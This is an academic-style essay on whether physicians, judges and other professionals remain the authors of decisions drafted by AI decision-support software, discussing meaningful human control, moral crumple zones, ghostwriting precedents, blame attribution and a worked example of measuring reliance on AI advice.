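The physician can give reasons for a decision only if she has them. Anscombe argued that someone who acts intentionally has practical knowledge, meaning that she knows what she is doing and why without observing herself. *Conceptualizing Agency* (Zhang and Varshney, 2025) illustrates this with a man sketching a robot. He knows what he is drawing without watching his hand, and he can answer a chain of "why?" questions that ends with the purpose of the sketch. If an AI tool draws the robot's arm and someone asks why it is shaded that way, he can say only that the tool did it.

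The physician is in a similar position when she can only read the drafted discharge note back to the man's family, because she is learning her own supposed reasons by observation. Looking things up is often harmless. Physicians read electrocardiograms to learn about a patient's heart, and a physician who has forgotten a case after a year may need her notes. The problem arises when she is signing the note and has to read it to find out why.

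Zhang and Varshney add that a "why?" question implies another person who can interpret and challenge the reply. They borrow the philosopher Ben Laurence's idea of epistemic deferment, in which someone acts intentionally as part of a group while relying on another member to know the full purpose. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the captain's plan, but he can explain his work by what the ship is doing and leave the rest of the explanation to the captain.

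Their own concept, relational intention, describes how such deference differs between relationships and shifts as a relationship changes. It draws on the anthropologist Alan Fiske's four models of relationships, which are based on authority, exchange, communal sharing and balanced reciprocity. A junior doctor may obey a consultant without question during a resuscitation and argue with her as an equal at the next day's case meeting. The junior doctor can act intentionally in both settings because the consultant knows the reason for the order and could give it.

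According to Zhang and Varshney, nobody can defer to an AI system in this way, because it lacks consciousness and cannot exchange reasons with people. Their argument makes a practical question about hospitals depend on a hard question about minds, and they list the nature of this "otherness" among the topics that need more work. A narrower claim about who has to answer the family is enough. If the physician defers to a cardiologist, she can pass on the family's question and the cardiologist has to answer it, but if she defers to the software, nobody has taken on that obligation. She can still use the score as evidence, much as she uses a laboratory result, but she must know for herself why the man is going home.

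### Patients, clients and defendants

Salloch and Eriksen propose that patients should be "fellow workers" in interpreting the output of decision support. They take Kant's phrase from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who reads him as treating reasoning as a shared activity among people who do not already agree and cannot dictate to one another. In shared decision-making, the doctor presents the evidence and the patient contributes informed preferences. Under this proposal, the patient can also point out something true that the doctor has missed.

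The man with chest pain could have done that, because he had felt the pain come back on the way to the toilet. If the physician had read the summary aloud and asked him what was missing, he would probably have told her.

Salloch and Eriksen also expect patients' questions to weaken automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. They cite research in which people reasoned in a more balanced way when they knew they would have to justify themselves but did not know which reasons would be required. Yet they report that making users more accountable has had little success in reducing automation bias, and a patient's questions are a form of accountability. They suggest that live dialogue creates a different kind of pressure, which is plausible but needs testing.

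A doctor is most likely to dismiss what a patient knows when software contradicts him. An opioid-risk score like NarxCare's can lead a doctor to disbelieve someone in real pain. Salloch and Eriksen connect this with epistemic injustice, the wrong of failing to respect someone as a person who knows things. The doctor may still refuse to prescribe the opioid, but she should consider both the patient's account and the score as evidence about his condition.

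Salloch and Eriksen accept that the ideal has to adapt to patients who are unconscious, confused or too frightened to reason with anyone. They also insist that fellow workers do not become liable for the result, so if the man forgets to mention the walk to the toilet, the discharge is not his fault. Following Watson, they distinguish addressing someone as able to respond to reasons from making him a target for sanctions.

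The idea needs more adjustment in a courtroom, because a defendant wants a low risk score. But he may also know that he was in hospital on the day he missed an earlier hearing. A judge who uses the score owes him a chance to say so before she decides and a response when she does, even if the law doesn't require her to give reasons. A social worker owes the same to a mother whose family history an AI system has summarised.

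Sim and Choo (2026), in *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, describe people's worries about AI in mental health peer support and in advance care planning, in which people record their wishes about treatment in case they later cannot speak for themselves. Participants who tried simulated AI agents for care planning asked whether the agent would make *their* decision or the *right* decision.

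Whether an AI agent reports a patient's wishes or infers them matters to the relatives who have to interpret those wishes. An agent that reports that a woman refused a ventilator in March can help her daughter speak for her and relieve some of the burden of doing so. If the agent instead infers that she would have changed her mind by now, it replaces the daughter's judgement, and the family may never know whose decision it was.

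Sim and Choo conclude that people need to see what role a system plays in the relationship, for example whether it summarises someone's preferences, refines them or speaks for the person. They call this relational legibility, and think it may matter more in such settings than an explanation of the model. They also ask for responsibility traceability, so that people can still see who answers for a decision AI influenced. Their short workshop paper draws on their earlier studies and does not show how common these worries are, but meeting both requests would have helped the man's family. They could have learned from a line on the discharge note that software wrote the history and that the physician had not checked it with him.

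### Colleagues and employers

Few physicians would willingly sign a note containing that line, and their reluctance would be useful, because other professionals rely on the note too. When the man's family doctor reads "I considered cardiac causes and judged the risk to be low", he may decide not to investigate the heart again, deferring to a judgement that nobody made. The summary had already disrupted communication between colleagues that night by leaving out the triage nurse's note. The physician owes her colleagues an honest record of what she assessed herself, and she owes it to the nurse to read that note.

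A professional and her employer have obligations to each other. The physician should tell the hospital when summaries leave out important facts, and should be frank about how she uses them. The hospital should give her the time and access she needs to check them. Baum and colleagues likewise argue that the organisation deploying an AI system must assign a competent person to oversee it, and that the provider must supply a system that someone can in fact oversee. They acknowledge that the overseer may have to work within employer policies she did not write.

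### The moral crumple zone

An employer can keep control of a system and leave a professional to answer for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents in complex automated systems and the media coverage of them. She introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over the system's behaviour, such as the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. The system may be protected in this way by accident or by design.

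The physician who clicked "accept" is only partly a moral crumple zone because, although she had eleven other patients and a misleading summary, she could have spoken to the man. A physician at the hospital that secretly cancels admissions is a clearer example. If she decides to admit a patient, a bed manager overrules her without telling her, and the patient dies at home, the family will find her name on the chart and be angry with her.

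Blaming her would be unfair, since accountability requires knowledge and control. It would also fail the family. They could ask her why the patient went home, but she could not tell them, because she had decided the opposite. The managers who wrote the policy could explain, but nobody would think to ask them, and the policy would stay in place for the next patient. Theories of meaningful human control address this mismatch between responsibility and control.

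Strict answerability does not permit this. It makes people answerable without fault, but only when they had an earlier chance to take precautions, and this physician could not guard against a policy she did not know about. Even where she is answerable, the family is entitled to an explanation from her, but not automatically to her punishment. If a hospital treats every explanation as an admission of guilt, its staff will soon stop giving them.

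AI agents could make such cases more common. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, anticipate that patients will expect physicians to explain or guarantee what these systems produce, which would make physicians the human face of systems that act largely by themselves. They acknowledge that this is informed speculation. If they are right, physicians will be vouching for many steps they had no practical way to inspect.

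### Would institutions answer better?

It may seem better to hold a hospital answerable than a tired physician. The hospital has the system's logs, can compare thousands of discharges, and can change the software or pay compensation. It will probably still exist in ten years, when the physician may have moved abroad. *Find the Gap* supports part of this objection, arguing that the individual and collective human agency behind AI systems should become more answerable to the people affected, and that the aim should be to make future conduct more responsible instead of only assigning blame for the past.

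The objection is correct about many questions. The hospital should explain why it accepts a 2 per cent risk and why its summary template leaves out nurses' notes. Salloch and Eriksen recommend that representative bodies, including patients or their advocates, help to settle trade-offs of this kind, which an individual physician could not legitimately settle at the bedside anyway. But the hospital cannot explain why this man went home unless somebody considered his case. If no physician formed a judgement about him, the hospital can report only what its policy was and what the records show.

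Baum and colleagues explain that one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. The overseer and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm, so nobody has to choose between them. Someone still has to decide who should answer first, and to which questions. They consider this a manageable governance problem, but their analysis covers only a single person overseeing AI agents. It sets aside cases in which an institution is the overseer or several people share the role, as is usual in a hospital. Unless someone has settled the order in advance, the physician and the hospital can each refer the family to the other.

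### Professional power over clients

A more troubling objection is that protecting professional judgement also protects professional power, and clients may feel that "professional authorship" leaves them at the professional's mercy. Doctors had wide freedom of judgement during the era of medical paternalism, and many patients fared badly as a result. A woman whose doctors have dismissed her pain for years may prefer software with no information about her reputation as a difficult patient. Ranisch and Salloch suggest that personal health agents could narrow the knowledge gap between patients and physicians.

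*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* makes a version of this objection. It accepts that software can weaken an operator's judgement, but argues that the proposed remedies, such as interfaces that prompt more reflection, mostly help the operator. A judge or caseworker could regain full use of her judgement, and the person affected by the decision would still be no better able to challenge or reshape it.

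Research on recourse starts from the affected person and asks what they would have to change to get a different result. The paper argues that this usually begins too late, after someone else has chosen the goal. Software might tell a disabled claimant which changes in her circumstances would qualify her for more hours of home care, when she would rather have help returning to work. Such limits matter most to people with few other sources of advice, who can come to rely mainly on one recommendation when planning their future. The paper recommends that institutions keep lasting records of the assumptions behind recommendations, let people revisit AI-mediated decisions, and offer second chances when a recommended path fails.

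The paper is mainly about choices that shape a whole life, and it offers a philosophical argument, not evidence that better support for operators leaves clients worse off. Its criticism is still sound, because professional freedom in high-stakes work is valuable largely because it benefits clients, so it cannot include the freedom to ignore them.

However, removing the professional's discretion would not by itself give power to the client. Much of that discretion would pass to whoever sets the software's thresholds, and a patient can question a physician more easily than he can question a committee at the company that sold the system. In Pettit's terms, a physician who must listen to her patient, give him reasons and face challenges to her decisions has power over him without dominating him. Her independence protects her from having a hospital or software decide for her, but it does not justify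 refusing to tell a patient who asks what the software recommended and why she disagreed.

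## How much must a professional contribute to count as the author?

A professional can give her own reasons for a decision only if she contributed to it, but the obvious ways to measure her contribution do not work.

The share of the words a professional wrote can be a poor measure of her contribution. Suppose a physician examines a man with chest pain, decides that he should stay for a second blood test, and dictates two sentences that the software expands into a page. She made every clinical judgement in the note, though she wrote little of it. If a colleague copied out the software's note by hand, he would write every word without making any of those judgements. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case by having people retype, word for word, personal goals that a language model had drafted for them. On average, these participants rated their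 authorship of the goals at 36 out of 100, compared with 95 for people who had written their own.

The number of edits is no better a measure of contribution, since a draft that is already right needs none. A physician could correct the punctuation in twelve places and leave the fatal omission, or could reverse the decision by adding the single sentence "Pain returned on walking."

Who had the first idea also matters little to authorship. The software might be the first to suggest a blood clot in the lung, and the physician might then examine the man's legs, order a scan and make the diagnosis. Or she might think "probably a pulled muscle" before the software produces anything, and never check. Clicking "accept" shows only that she did not stop the discharge.

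In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) rejects all of these measures when taken alone. Cao argues that authorship depends on whether a person's judgement and reasons shaped the work, and develops this idea from a theory about weapons.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons before anyone had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a person's presence in the process is not enough. An operator whose job is to push a button when a light comes on may lack the information or options to influence anything important, and even an operator with real influence may misunderstand what the system can do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds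 that pace and scale are also a problem, because some systems work far faster than anyone could supervise.

Their account adapts a theory of "guidance control" by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, and it has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that people can follow the outcome back to at least one human who helped design or operate the system. That person must have "a proper moral understanding", a phrase quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision support.

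*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking, unlike control in the ordinary engineering sense, depends more on whether the system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals than on whether they operate it directly. A heart monitor can satisfy tracking while the cardiologist is asleep if it sounds an alarm exactly when the cardiologist would want it to.

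The chest-pain software failed to track the relevant reasons. Its summary was meant to tell physicians what bears on a discharge, but it left out pain on walking, which was in the record. The verdict that it failed depends on whose reasons count. If the hospital bought the software mainly to free beds, the software may have tracked the managers' reasons very well.

Suppose the vendor repairs the fault so that summaries include the nurses' notes, and a senior doctor who understands the system's limits takes responsibility for its use. Both conditions for meaningful human control are then plausibly met, because tracing needs only some suitable person in the chain, and that can be the senior doctor. Meaningful human control is a relation between a system and the people responsible for it, so it can exist even when a night physician clicks "accept" without reading the improved summary. That physician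 is still not the author of the discharge, because authorship requires the reasons of the particular person who signs.

### Cao's conditions at the bedside

Cao noticed a different difficulty, which is that tracking seems to assume that people already have their reasons and need the system only to respond to them, whereas artists often find out what they want to express by working on it. In Cao's example, a user asks for a picture of a cat in boots and gets one. The system appears to have tracked the request perfectly, but the request contained almost no reasons, and the system's default style determined everything else. Similarly, a physician who types "chest pain, ECG normal, discharge" and receives a page of clinical reasoning has left most of that reasoning to the system.

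Cao therefore proposes "dynamic-reflexive tracking", which has four conditions and a minimal tracing requirement. These need some adjustment for medicine, where originality is not the aim. Cao suggests that creators ask themselves, among other questions, whether another person who entered a similar prompt would get almost the same work. If the answer is yes, a novelist should worry, but a physician should be reassured, because two good doctors who see the same patient ought to reach the same decision.

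**Reasons that can form over time.** A creator must be able to form and change her reasons as she works, without being held to her first prompt or past preferences. A painter may discover halfway through that her picture is about something else. A physician's purpose stays the same, but her assessment may change completely when the patient mentions the walk to the toilet, so she must be able to revise it until she signs. Cao also warns of a loop in which a system predicts what a user likes, the user accepts it, and the acceptance becomes further data. If a drafting tool has learned from three hundred discharges that a physician usually writes "low suspicion of a cardiac cause", it will suggest that phrase, which sounds like her, for this man too.

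**Reflective uptake** requires that the creator be able to evaluate a change in her reasons and accept or reject it, so that the system does not simply shape her preferences. Cao does not require her to put everything into words. A sense that "something is wrong here" counts if it consistently affects what she rejects and revises, and if she can reflect on it later. This suits medicine up to a point, because an experienced physician may be worried by a patient's colour before she can say why, and that worry is reason enough to keep him for three more hours. But if she sends him home, she must be able to explain the decision to his family, so professional authorship demands more explicit reasons than Cao asks of artists.

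People can invent reasons afterwards, as when someone looks at a successful image and claims to have intended it all along. Cao replies that a reason counts only if it affected what the person chose or rejected along the way. The risk of invented reasons is greater when software drafts a discharge note, because it writes the clinician's rationalisation in the first person before she signs.

This condition resembles the test of changing the facts while keeping the AI's output the same, but the evidence Cao suggests for it would mislead a hospital. Cao wants researchers to compare what creators report with their revision histories, rejected drafts and changes of direction. Researchers can learn a lot about a songwriter from such records, but when a recommendation is correct, a careful physician and a careless one both leave a single click and no edits. A hospital could distinguish the two physicians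 only in cases where the software was wrong.

**Power to reject and redirect.** A creator must be able to reject an output in a way that changes later outputs, and to start in a direction the system did not offer. Cao observes that outputs often return to a default style however often the user objects. If the physician deletes "pain at rest only" and the next draft restores it, she can reject the wording but has little control over the note. Redirection matters when the screen offers "discharge" and "admit" and she wants to keep the man in a chair for three hours and repeat the blood test. That plan is not original, and clinical guidelines rule out many directions for good reasons, so she needs much less freedom than an artist does.

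Under the minimal tracing requirement, an identifiable person must understand what the AI did in the task, know its capabilities and limits, and be able to answer for the key choices. For a signature to show authorship, that person must be the signer. The physician needs to know that the model's summaries can leave out nurses' notes, but she doesn't need to know how engineers trained it.

Cao presents the conditions as necessary but not sufficient for authorship, and as a philosophical standard that nobody has yet turned into a measurement. They also have a more specific gap for professional work, because a physician could form her reasons gradually, reflect on them, act on them and overrule the software twice while relying on the summary and never seeing the patient. Her reasons must respond to the patient as well as shape the decision, whereas a novelist's need only shape the novel. Professional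 authorship therefore also requires that the physician, or someone whose word she has grounds to trust, has checked the decisive facts firsthand.

### Who set the standard?

A physician can meet all these conditions and still apply a standard that nobody in the hospital ever considered. Walton (2026) makes this the central problem of *The Decision No One Authored*. The paper is self-published and not peer-reviewed, and Walton discloses that he runs a company that builds AI systems for small businesses. Judged on its merits, much of the argument is sound.

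Walton's main example is a recruiter who uses software to rank job applicants by how likely each is to become a "high performer". She can override any ranking, and the firm can name her as the person who decided. But she adopted her definition of merit from the vendor and the firm's old hiring data without examining it. Walton concludes that the recruiter controls the system's operation but has not authored the "evaluative frame", meaning the purpose and standards by which she judges its output.

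The chest-pain software has such a frame too. Somebody chose to predict heart attack or death within thirty days rather than return to hospital, and to recommend discharge when the risk is below 2 per cent rather than 1 per cent. These choices trade off missed heart attacks against unnecessary admissions, but the physician sees only the result as a green number.

Walton locates authorship at five points: the ends a system serves, the standards for its output, the verification of that output, its acceptance as a basis for action, and the final form that someone takes responsibility for. People can settle the ends and standards once, away from the bedside, but the other three arise again with every patient.

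A defender of meaningful human control might object that Walton has added nothing, because tracking requires a response to the *relevant* moral reasons, so a system with a biased definition of merit already fails. Walton replies that authorship and correctness are distinct. Software that sorts customer complaints may use a definition of urgency that everyone would accept, although no one using it has ever thought about it. A commander who deliberately chooses an unlawful use of an autonomous weapon is the author of a wrong. This reply is persuasive, since a professional can be the author of a decision without being right.

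Taken strictly, though, the view could disqualify almost every professional, since few physicians have set any clinical standard themselves. Walton's solution is that professionals can adopt standards they did not set. The medical profession sets and revises its standards openly, and a physician adopts them when she enters a practice that holds her to them. A department does not adopt a threshold just by buying software that contains it, but the 2 per cent figure could still become the department's own if its doctors reviewed their missed cases, argued about the trade-off and agreed to accept that risk.

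Walton also describes a physician who uses AI to draft a note, reads it against what happened in the room, corrects it and signs. He considers her authorship intact, "however fast she signs". That is too generous if she signs faster than anyone could read. She can also check the draft only against what she remembers. She would notice an invented remark from her own conversation with the patient, but not if the draft left out something he told a nurse before she met him.

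### Clerks, junior doctors and ghostwriters

According to *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (Re, 2024), American law clerks draft the vast majority of judicial opinions and remain officially anonymous. Re compares this arrangement to an artist's studio, where a master manages the apprentices' work and signs it. Clerks' drafting is a hard case for any strict view of authorship because courts depend on authorship more than most institutions do. People expect the deciding court itself to justify its ruling, and it isn't enough for them that someone else could have justified it.

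Re's classification helps explain why clerks are acceptable. An appeal involves a legal rule, a result and a written opinion, and for each, a judge can work without AI, take guidance from it or delegate to it. The same options exist with a clerk. A judge who settles the rule and the result herself and has the clerk draft only the opinion still makes the decision. In 2023 Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, described using ChatGPT in a similar way. He asked it to summarise an area of law and put the paragraph in his judgment. He said he already knew the answer and had been about to write the same thing. The physician who clicked "accept", by contrast, delegated both the result and the prose.

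Deciding and writing are not completely separate, however. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "will not write", meaning that trying to justify a result persuades them that it is wrong. A clerk who struggles with a draft can tell the judge. Re thinks AI could help by proposing counterarguments and criticising drafts, but he also expects it to produce a good opinion for almost any conclusion in a contested case. If it does, a judge who asks only for a draft may lose a useful warning, because the argument for the wrong result will read as smoothly as the argument for the right one. Similarly, nothing in the discharge note's prose suggested that the man should have stayed.

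Medicine's closest equivalent is the junior doctor whose note a senior doctor signs. This works because the junior has examined the patient. If the senior asks whether walking brought on the pain, the junior can tell her, or admit he didn't ask and go back to find out. He is the author of the assessment, and she is the author of the decision to rely on it. Cao's account allows for such shared authorship, as long as each person's share of the credit matches the decisions their own reasons shaped. When software drafts the note, nobody has done the junior's part unless the physician does it herself or finds someone who did. The triage nurse had already done the most important part of it that night.

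Ghostwriting is more common than either, but it is a weaker precedent. Anderson (2026), in *What if I told you the 'AI slop' debate was over 100 years old?*, traces the word to a 1908 newspaper story about a writer who earned $5,000 for helping a society woman with a book. A ghostwritten memoir can be honest, since the client lived the life and the ghostwriter supplies the sentences. But clients do not always stand behind the result. Anderson recounts that the politician Kristi Noem blamed her ghostwriter for her memoir's claim that she had met Kim Jong Un. A physician who blamed whoever drafted her discharge note for a claim in it would be admitting that she was not its author.

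Readers also object to borrowed words when they take those words as evidence of someone's thought. After a fatal shooting at Michigan State University in 2023, Vanderbilt University sent its students a message about community, and a line in tiny type disclosed that it came from ChatGPT. The disclosure did not satisfy the students, who had wanted a person to reflect on what had happened. A discharge note is more like that message than like a memoir, because the family doctor reads it as evidence that somebody considered the man's heart.

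Anderson also describes a nineteenth-century sculptor who went to court to rebut a claim that his assistant had completed his works. The judge accepted that an artist could honestly use some mechanical help, but said that beyond a certain point it became dishonest. The judge then made the sculptor model a bust on the spot, which could show that he was able to sculpt but not that he had made the disputed works. A hospital that tests its physicians without software faces the same limit, because a good result does not show whether the physician or the software decided last night's discharges.

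In the acceptable versions of these arrangements, the person who signs has her own grounds for the decision, somebody has done the first-hand work, the drafter can answer questions and raise objections, and readers are not misled about how the text was written. A physician who uses AI can still have her own grounds and be honest with readers. The software can also help with questions, for example by finding the nurse's note when she asks for it. But it has not examined the patient, and it has no duty to raise concerns about the case.

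She therefore has to do more first-hand checking than a senior doctor who signs a trusted junior's note. To count as the author, she needs her own grounds for judging the points that could have changed the decision: what brings the pain on, what the electrocardiogram shows, whether the blood test came too early, and how much risk is acceptable. The software can still write every sentence of the note.

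### Feeling like the author

Researchers have repeatedly measured people's sense of owning a text, which is easier to measure than their authorship of it. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler et al., 2024) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which earlier language models wrote personalised texts. Participants did not consider themselves the owners or authors of the AI's text, yet they did not publicly name the AI as author. Personalising the text did not change this ghostwriter effect, but participants felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. A person's name on a document is therefore weak evidence even that they feel they own it.

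The experiment by Chi and colleagues is larger and followed people over time. It began with 470 American adults, who each wrote at least 100 words reflecting on the past year. Some then wrote three goals of their own, while the others retyped three goals that GPT-5.2 had drafted from their reflections. The AI's goals scored higher on qualities such as being specific and measurable, averaging 4.69 on a five-point scale against 3.70 for people's own goals, and a separate check with human raters found a similar gap. But people felt less ownership of the AI's goals, with an average rating of 4.19 out of 7 against 6.22 for their own, and were less committed to them.

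Two weeks later, 332 participants returned. Of those who had written their own goals, 73 per cent said they had acted on at least two, compared with 47 per cent of those with AI-written goals. The loss of ownership was about 55 per cent larger among people with low confidence in their general abilities than among those with high confidence. Chi and colleagues suggest that people with low confidence are also the most likely to ask AI for help.

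The experiment tested only complete delegation, since participants could not change the goals the AI wrote, and it relied on their own reports of what they had done. The statistical analysis suggests that lost ownership weakened their commitment, but the researchers did not vary ownership separately from authorship, so another effect of being handed a goal could be responsible. The result may apply to a treatment plan that a doctor must pursue for months, but it is less relevant to a discharge note, which is finished once she signs it.

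A professional's sense of authorship can be mistaken. Chi and colleagues mention the "IKEA effect", in which people value a product more because they put effort into assembling it, whatever its quality. A physician who spends ten minutes polishing a note drafted by software may likewise feel that it is hers without having thought about the patient's heart. Another physician who reasoned carefully and dictated her conclusions may feel that the software's prose doesn't sound like her, even though the decision is still hers.

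### Credit and blame

Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, asked 602 participants to consider an author who had received a low, medium or high level of help with a short novel, from either a person or an AI. The more help the author received, the less authorship, creatorship and responsibility participants assigned to the author, whether the help came from a person or an AI. Participants assigned more of all three to a human assistant than to an AI that gave the same help, and thought it more important to disclose the human's help. The study measured how people attribute authorship, not whether they attribute it correctly, and the amount of help is only a rough guide to whose reasons shaped the work.

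Cao draws on an argument by Porsdam Mann and others (2023) that generative AI creates an asymmetry between credit and blame. People blame the user fully when AI-assisted work does harm, because a human usually chose to publish it or act on it, but they give the system part of the credit when the work is good.

Some experimental evidence supports the claim about blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed the human more than the AI even when the human had little agency, with average ratings of 86.5 and 57.2. With moderate human agency, the ratings were 93.8 and 25.3. An earlier study of AI in hiring, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), found that when a system gave a discriminatory explanation for its decision, participants blamed its developers and users more but did not blame the system more.

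An experiment with real money suggests the opposite. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants at a German university could do a task themselves or delegate it, and others could then raise or cut their pay. Participants who delegated to a machine escaped some of the blame for a bad outcome, but those who delegated to a human did not. The result may differ because these participants openly handed over the task, while a professional who signs a document presents its judgement as her own, but nobody has tested that explanation. Formosa and colleagues' results do not fit the asymmetry neatly either, because responsibility fell along with authorship, although their participants were judging a novel, not a harm.

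Some of the asymmetry is fair, because people can be to blame for what they failed to do but earn credit only for what they contributed. The physician who clicked "accept" contributed nothing to getting the decision right, so she deserves no credit if the man with chest pain goes home and stays well. She may still deserve blame if he dies, because her role required her to check.

The asymmetry is unfair to a physician who did author the decision. Suppose she reads the nurse's note, overrules the software and keeps the man, and the second blood test shows a heart attack. The hospital may well report the case as a success for its AI-supported chest-pain service. If the test had come back normal, the hospital's records would show that she ignored a correct recommendation and kept a bed occupied for three hours.

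## How does AI assistance change professional judgement, and how is that measured?

AHRQ, a United States government agency for healthcare research, warns that hospitals cannot always rely on physicians to check software recommendations well. This is hard to test from a hospital's records, which look the same whether a physician agrees with the software after careful thought or simply clicks "accept".

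### Judging before and after the advice

Researchers avoid this problem by asking for two judgements. A person studies the case alone and commits to an answer, then sees the AI's advice and answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used this sequence.

Suppose a physician must either admit or discharge each patient, and someone later establishes which was right. When her first judgement matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or simply agreed with it, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) excludes such cases. When her judgement and the advice differ, one of them is right, and she either keeps her view or switches. The table shows the four possible outcomes, with figures for 200 invented patients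 with chest pain.

| Her first judgement | The advice | What she does | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her view | Correct self-reliance | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her view | Incorrect self-reliance | 6 |

Two rates summarise the table. Self-reliance is the rate at which she keeps her view when her first judgement is right and the advice is wrong. AI reliance is the rate at which she switches when her first judgement is wrong and the advice is right.

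- Self-reliance = 11 / (11 + 9) = 55 per cent
- AI reliance = 24 / (24 + 6) = 80 per cent

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when it is wrong, so both rates would ideally be 100 per cent.

In the other 150 cases the physician and the software agreed from the start, and they were right in 130 and wrong in 20. Across all 200 patients, her accuracy rose from 75 per cent (150 patients) before she saw the advice to 82.5 per cent (165 patients) afterwards. The net gain of 15 is the 24 errors she corrected minus the nine correct judgements she abandoned. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would record a success, and on the whole its patients would be better off, but it would not learn that she gave up almost half of the correct judgements that the software contradicted.

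Accuracy can improve when the physician contributes nothing. If she had copied every AI recommendation, her decisions would have been correct for 160 patients, ten more than on her own. Her AI reliance would have been 100 per cent and her self-reliance zero.

The rates are less precise than they look. Only 20 of the 200 cases contribute to self-reliance, so a measured rate of 55 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 34 to 74 per cent. The problem gets worse as physicians and software improve, because they disagree with each other less often. A department where both are good might need thousands of cases to find out whether its physicians can resist a bad recommendation.

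The rates also do not measure why someone switched. Suppose the software recommends admission and mentions that the patient's father died of a heart attack at fifty. One physician switches because she had not known this, and another because the software is usually right. Both count as correct AI reliance, but only the first has acquired a reason of her own for admitting this patient. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found that people treat an adviser's reasons and its conclusion separately. They had 121 members of the public choose among three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. Participants most often chose the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite course, which received 40 per cent of selections.

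### When the advice comes first

The measure requires the physician to judge the case before she sees the advice, because otherwise there is no first judgement to compare with her final one. If she sees the advice first and sends home a patient who should have stayed, researchers can't tell whether the advice led her to abandon a correct view or she would have made the same mistake without it.

Some researchers use a simpler scoring method that needs no first judgement and counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found this method in ten of the 22 studies. In the invented example, the software was wrong about 40 patients and the physician ended up agreeing with it about 29 of them, so the simpler method gives an over-reliance rate of 72.5 per cent. But her first judgement was also wrong for 20 of those 29 patients, and the method cannot distinguish them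 from the nine for whom the software's advice led her to change a correct judgement.

People may also defer more to an AI recommendation when they see it first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research that found this effect, including among physicians. The effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. The chest-pain software presents its summary, risk estimate and recommendation before the physician has met the patient. The hospital has therefore chosen the order most likely to produce deference, and that order also prevents it from measuring how much physicians defer.

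To use the two-judgement design, the hospital would have to withhold both the summary and the recommendation until the physician had recorded her first judgement. If she had already read in the summary that the man has "pain at rest only", she would be relying on evidence the software selected. Her first judgement would then probably match the recommendation, which would exclude the case from the calculation.

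Even when professionals judge a case from the raw record before seeing an AI's advice, their earlier use of the AI may influence that judgement. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people classify fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from an AI model trained on either balanced data or data with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced version made it harder for participants to rely on the model when it was right and not when it was wrong, while the balanced version helped them improve over time. After registering their plan, the researchers noticed that repeated contact with the AI could influence the answers participants gave before seeing its advice, so they added the order of the trials to their analysis.

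This matters for the physician whose threshold for an acceptable risk drifted from 1 to 2 per cent. At the start she would often have disagreed with the software, and the two-judgement design would have recorded whether she kept her own judgement. Two years later, her first judgement usually matches the software's before she sees it. Her self-reliance rate might still be excellent, because it counts only the few cases where they differ. A hospital could detect the drift only by keeping the first judgements she made early on and comparing them with her later ones on similar patients.

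### Feeling in control and being in control

Asking professionals whether they feel in control takes much less work than collecting two judgements on every case, but their answers can be mistaken. Didion and colleagues' experiments suggest that people can misjudge their agency even over keypresses, and clinical work gives them more opportunities to do so.

*Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 randomised crossover study in which clinicians worked with and without AI. The AI made them faster and more accurate overall, but nearly half of the errors they made with its help were associated with being misled by it. In interviews, all the clinicians were optimistic about their AI-assisted performance and denied that the AI had misled them.

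They were probably sincere. Someone who notices that a suggestion is wrong can reject it, so the suggestions that mislead her are mostly ones that seemed right at the time. She then remembers reaching a conclusion but not being steered. Researchers therefore have to measure exercised agency, meaning the influence that her own reasons actually had on the decision, by what she does under different conditions.

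Ratings of trust have a similar weakness, because they don't show whether someone can tell good advice from bad. Twenty of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also collected subjective ratings, such as confidence, trust or mental effort. The two reviewers point out that a person may trust a system highly because it agrees with her, or may distrust it and still have to use it.

Questionnaires are still the best way to learn some things, such as whether a physician feels unable to disagree with the software when the waiting room is full. A log of her clicks would not show this.

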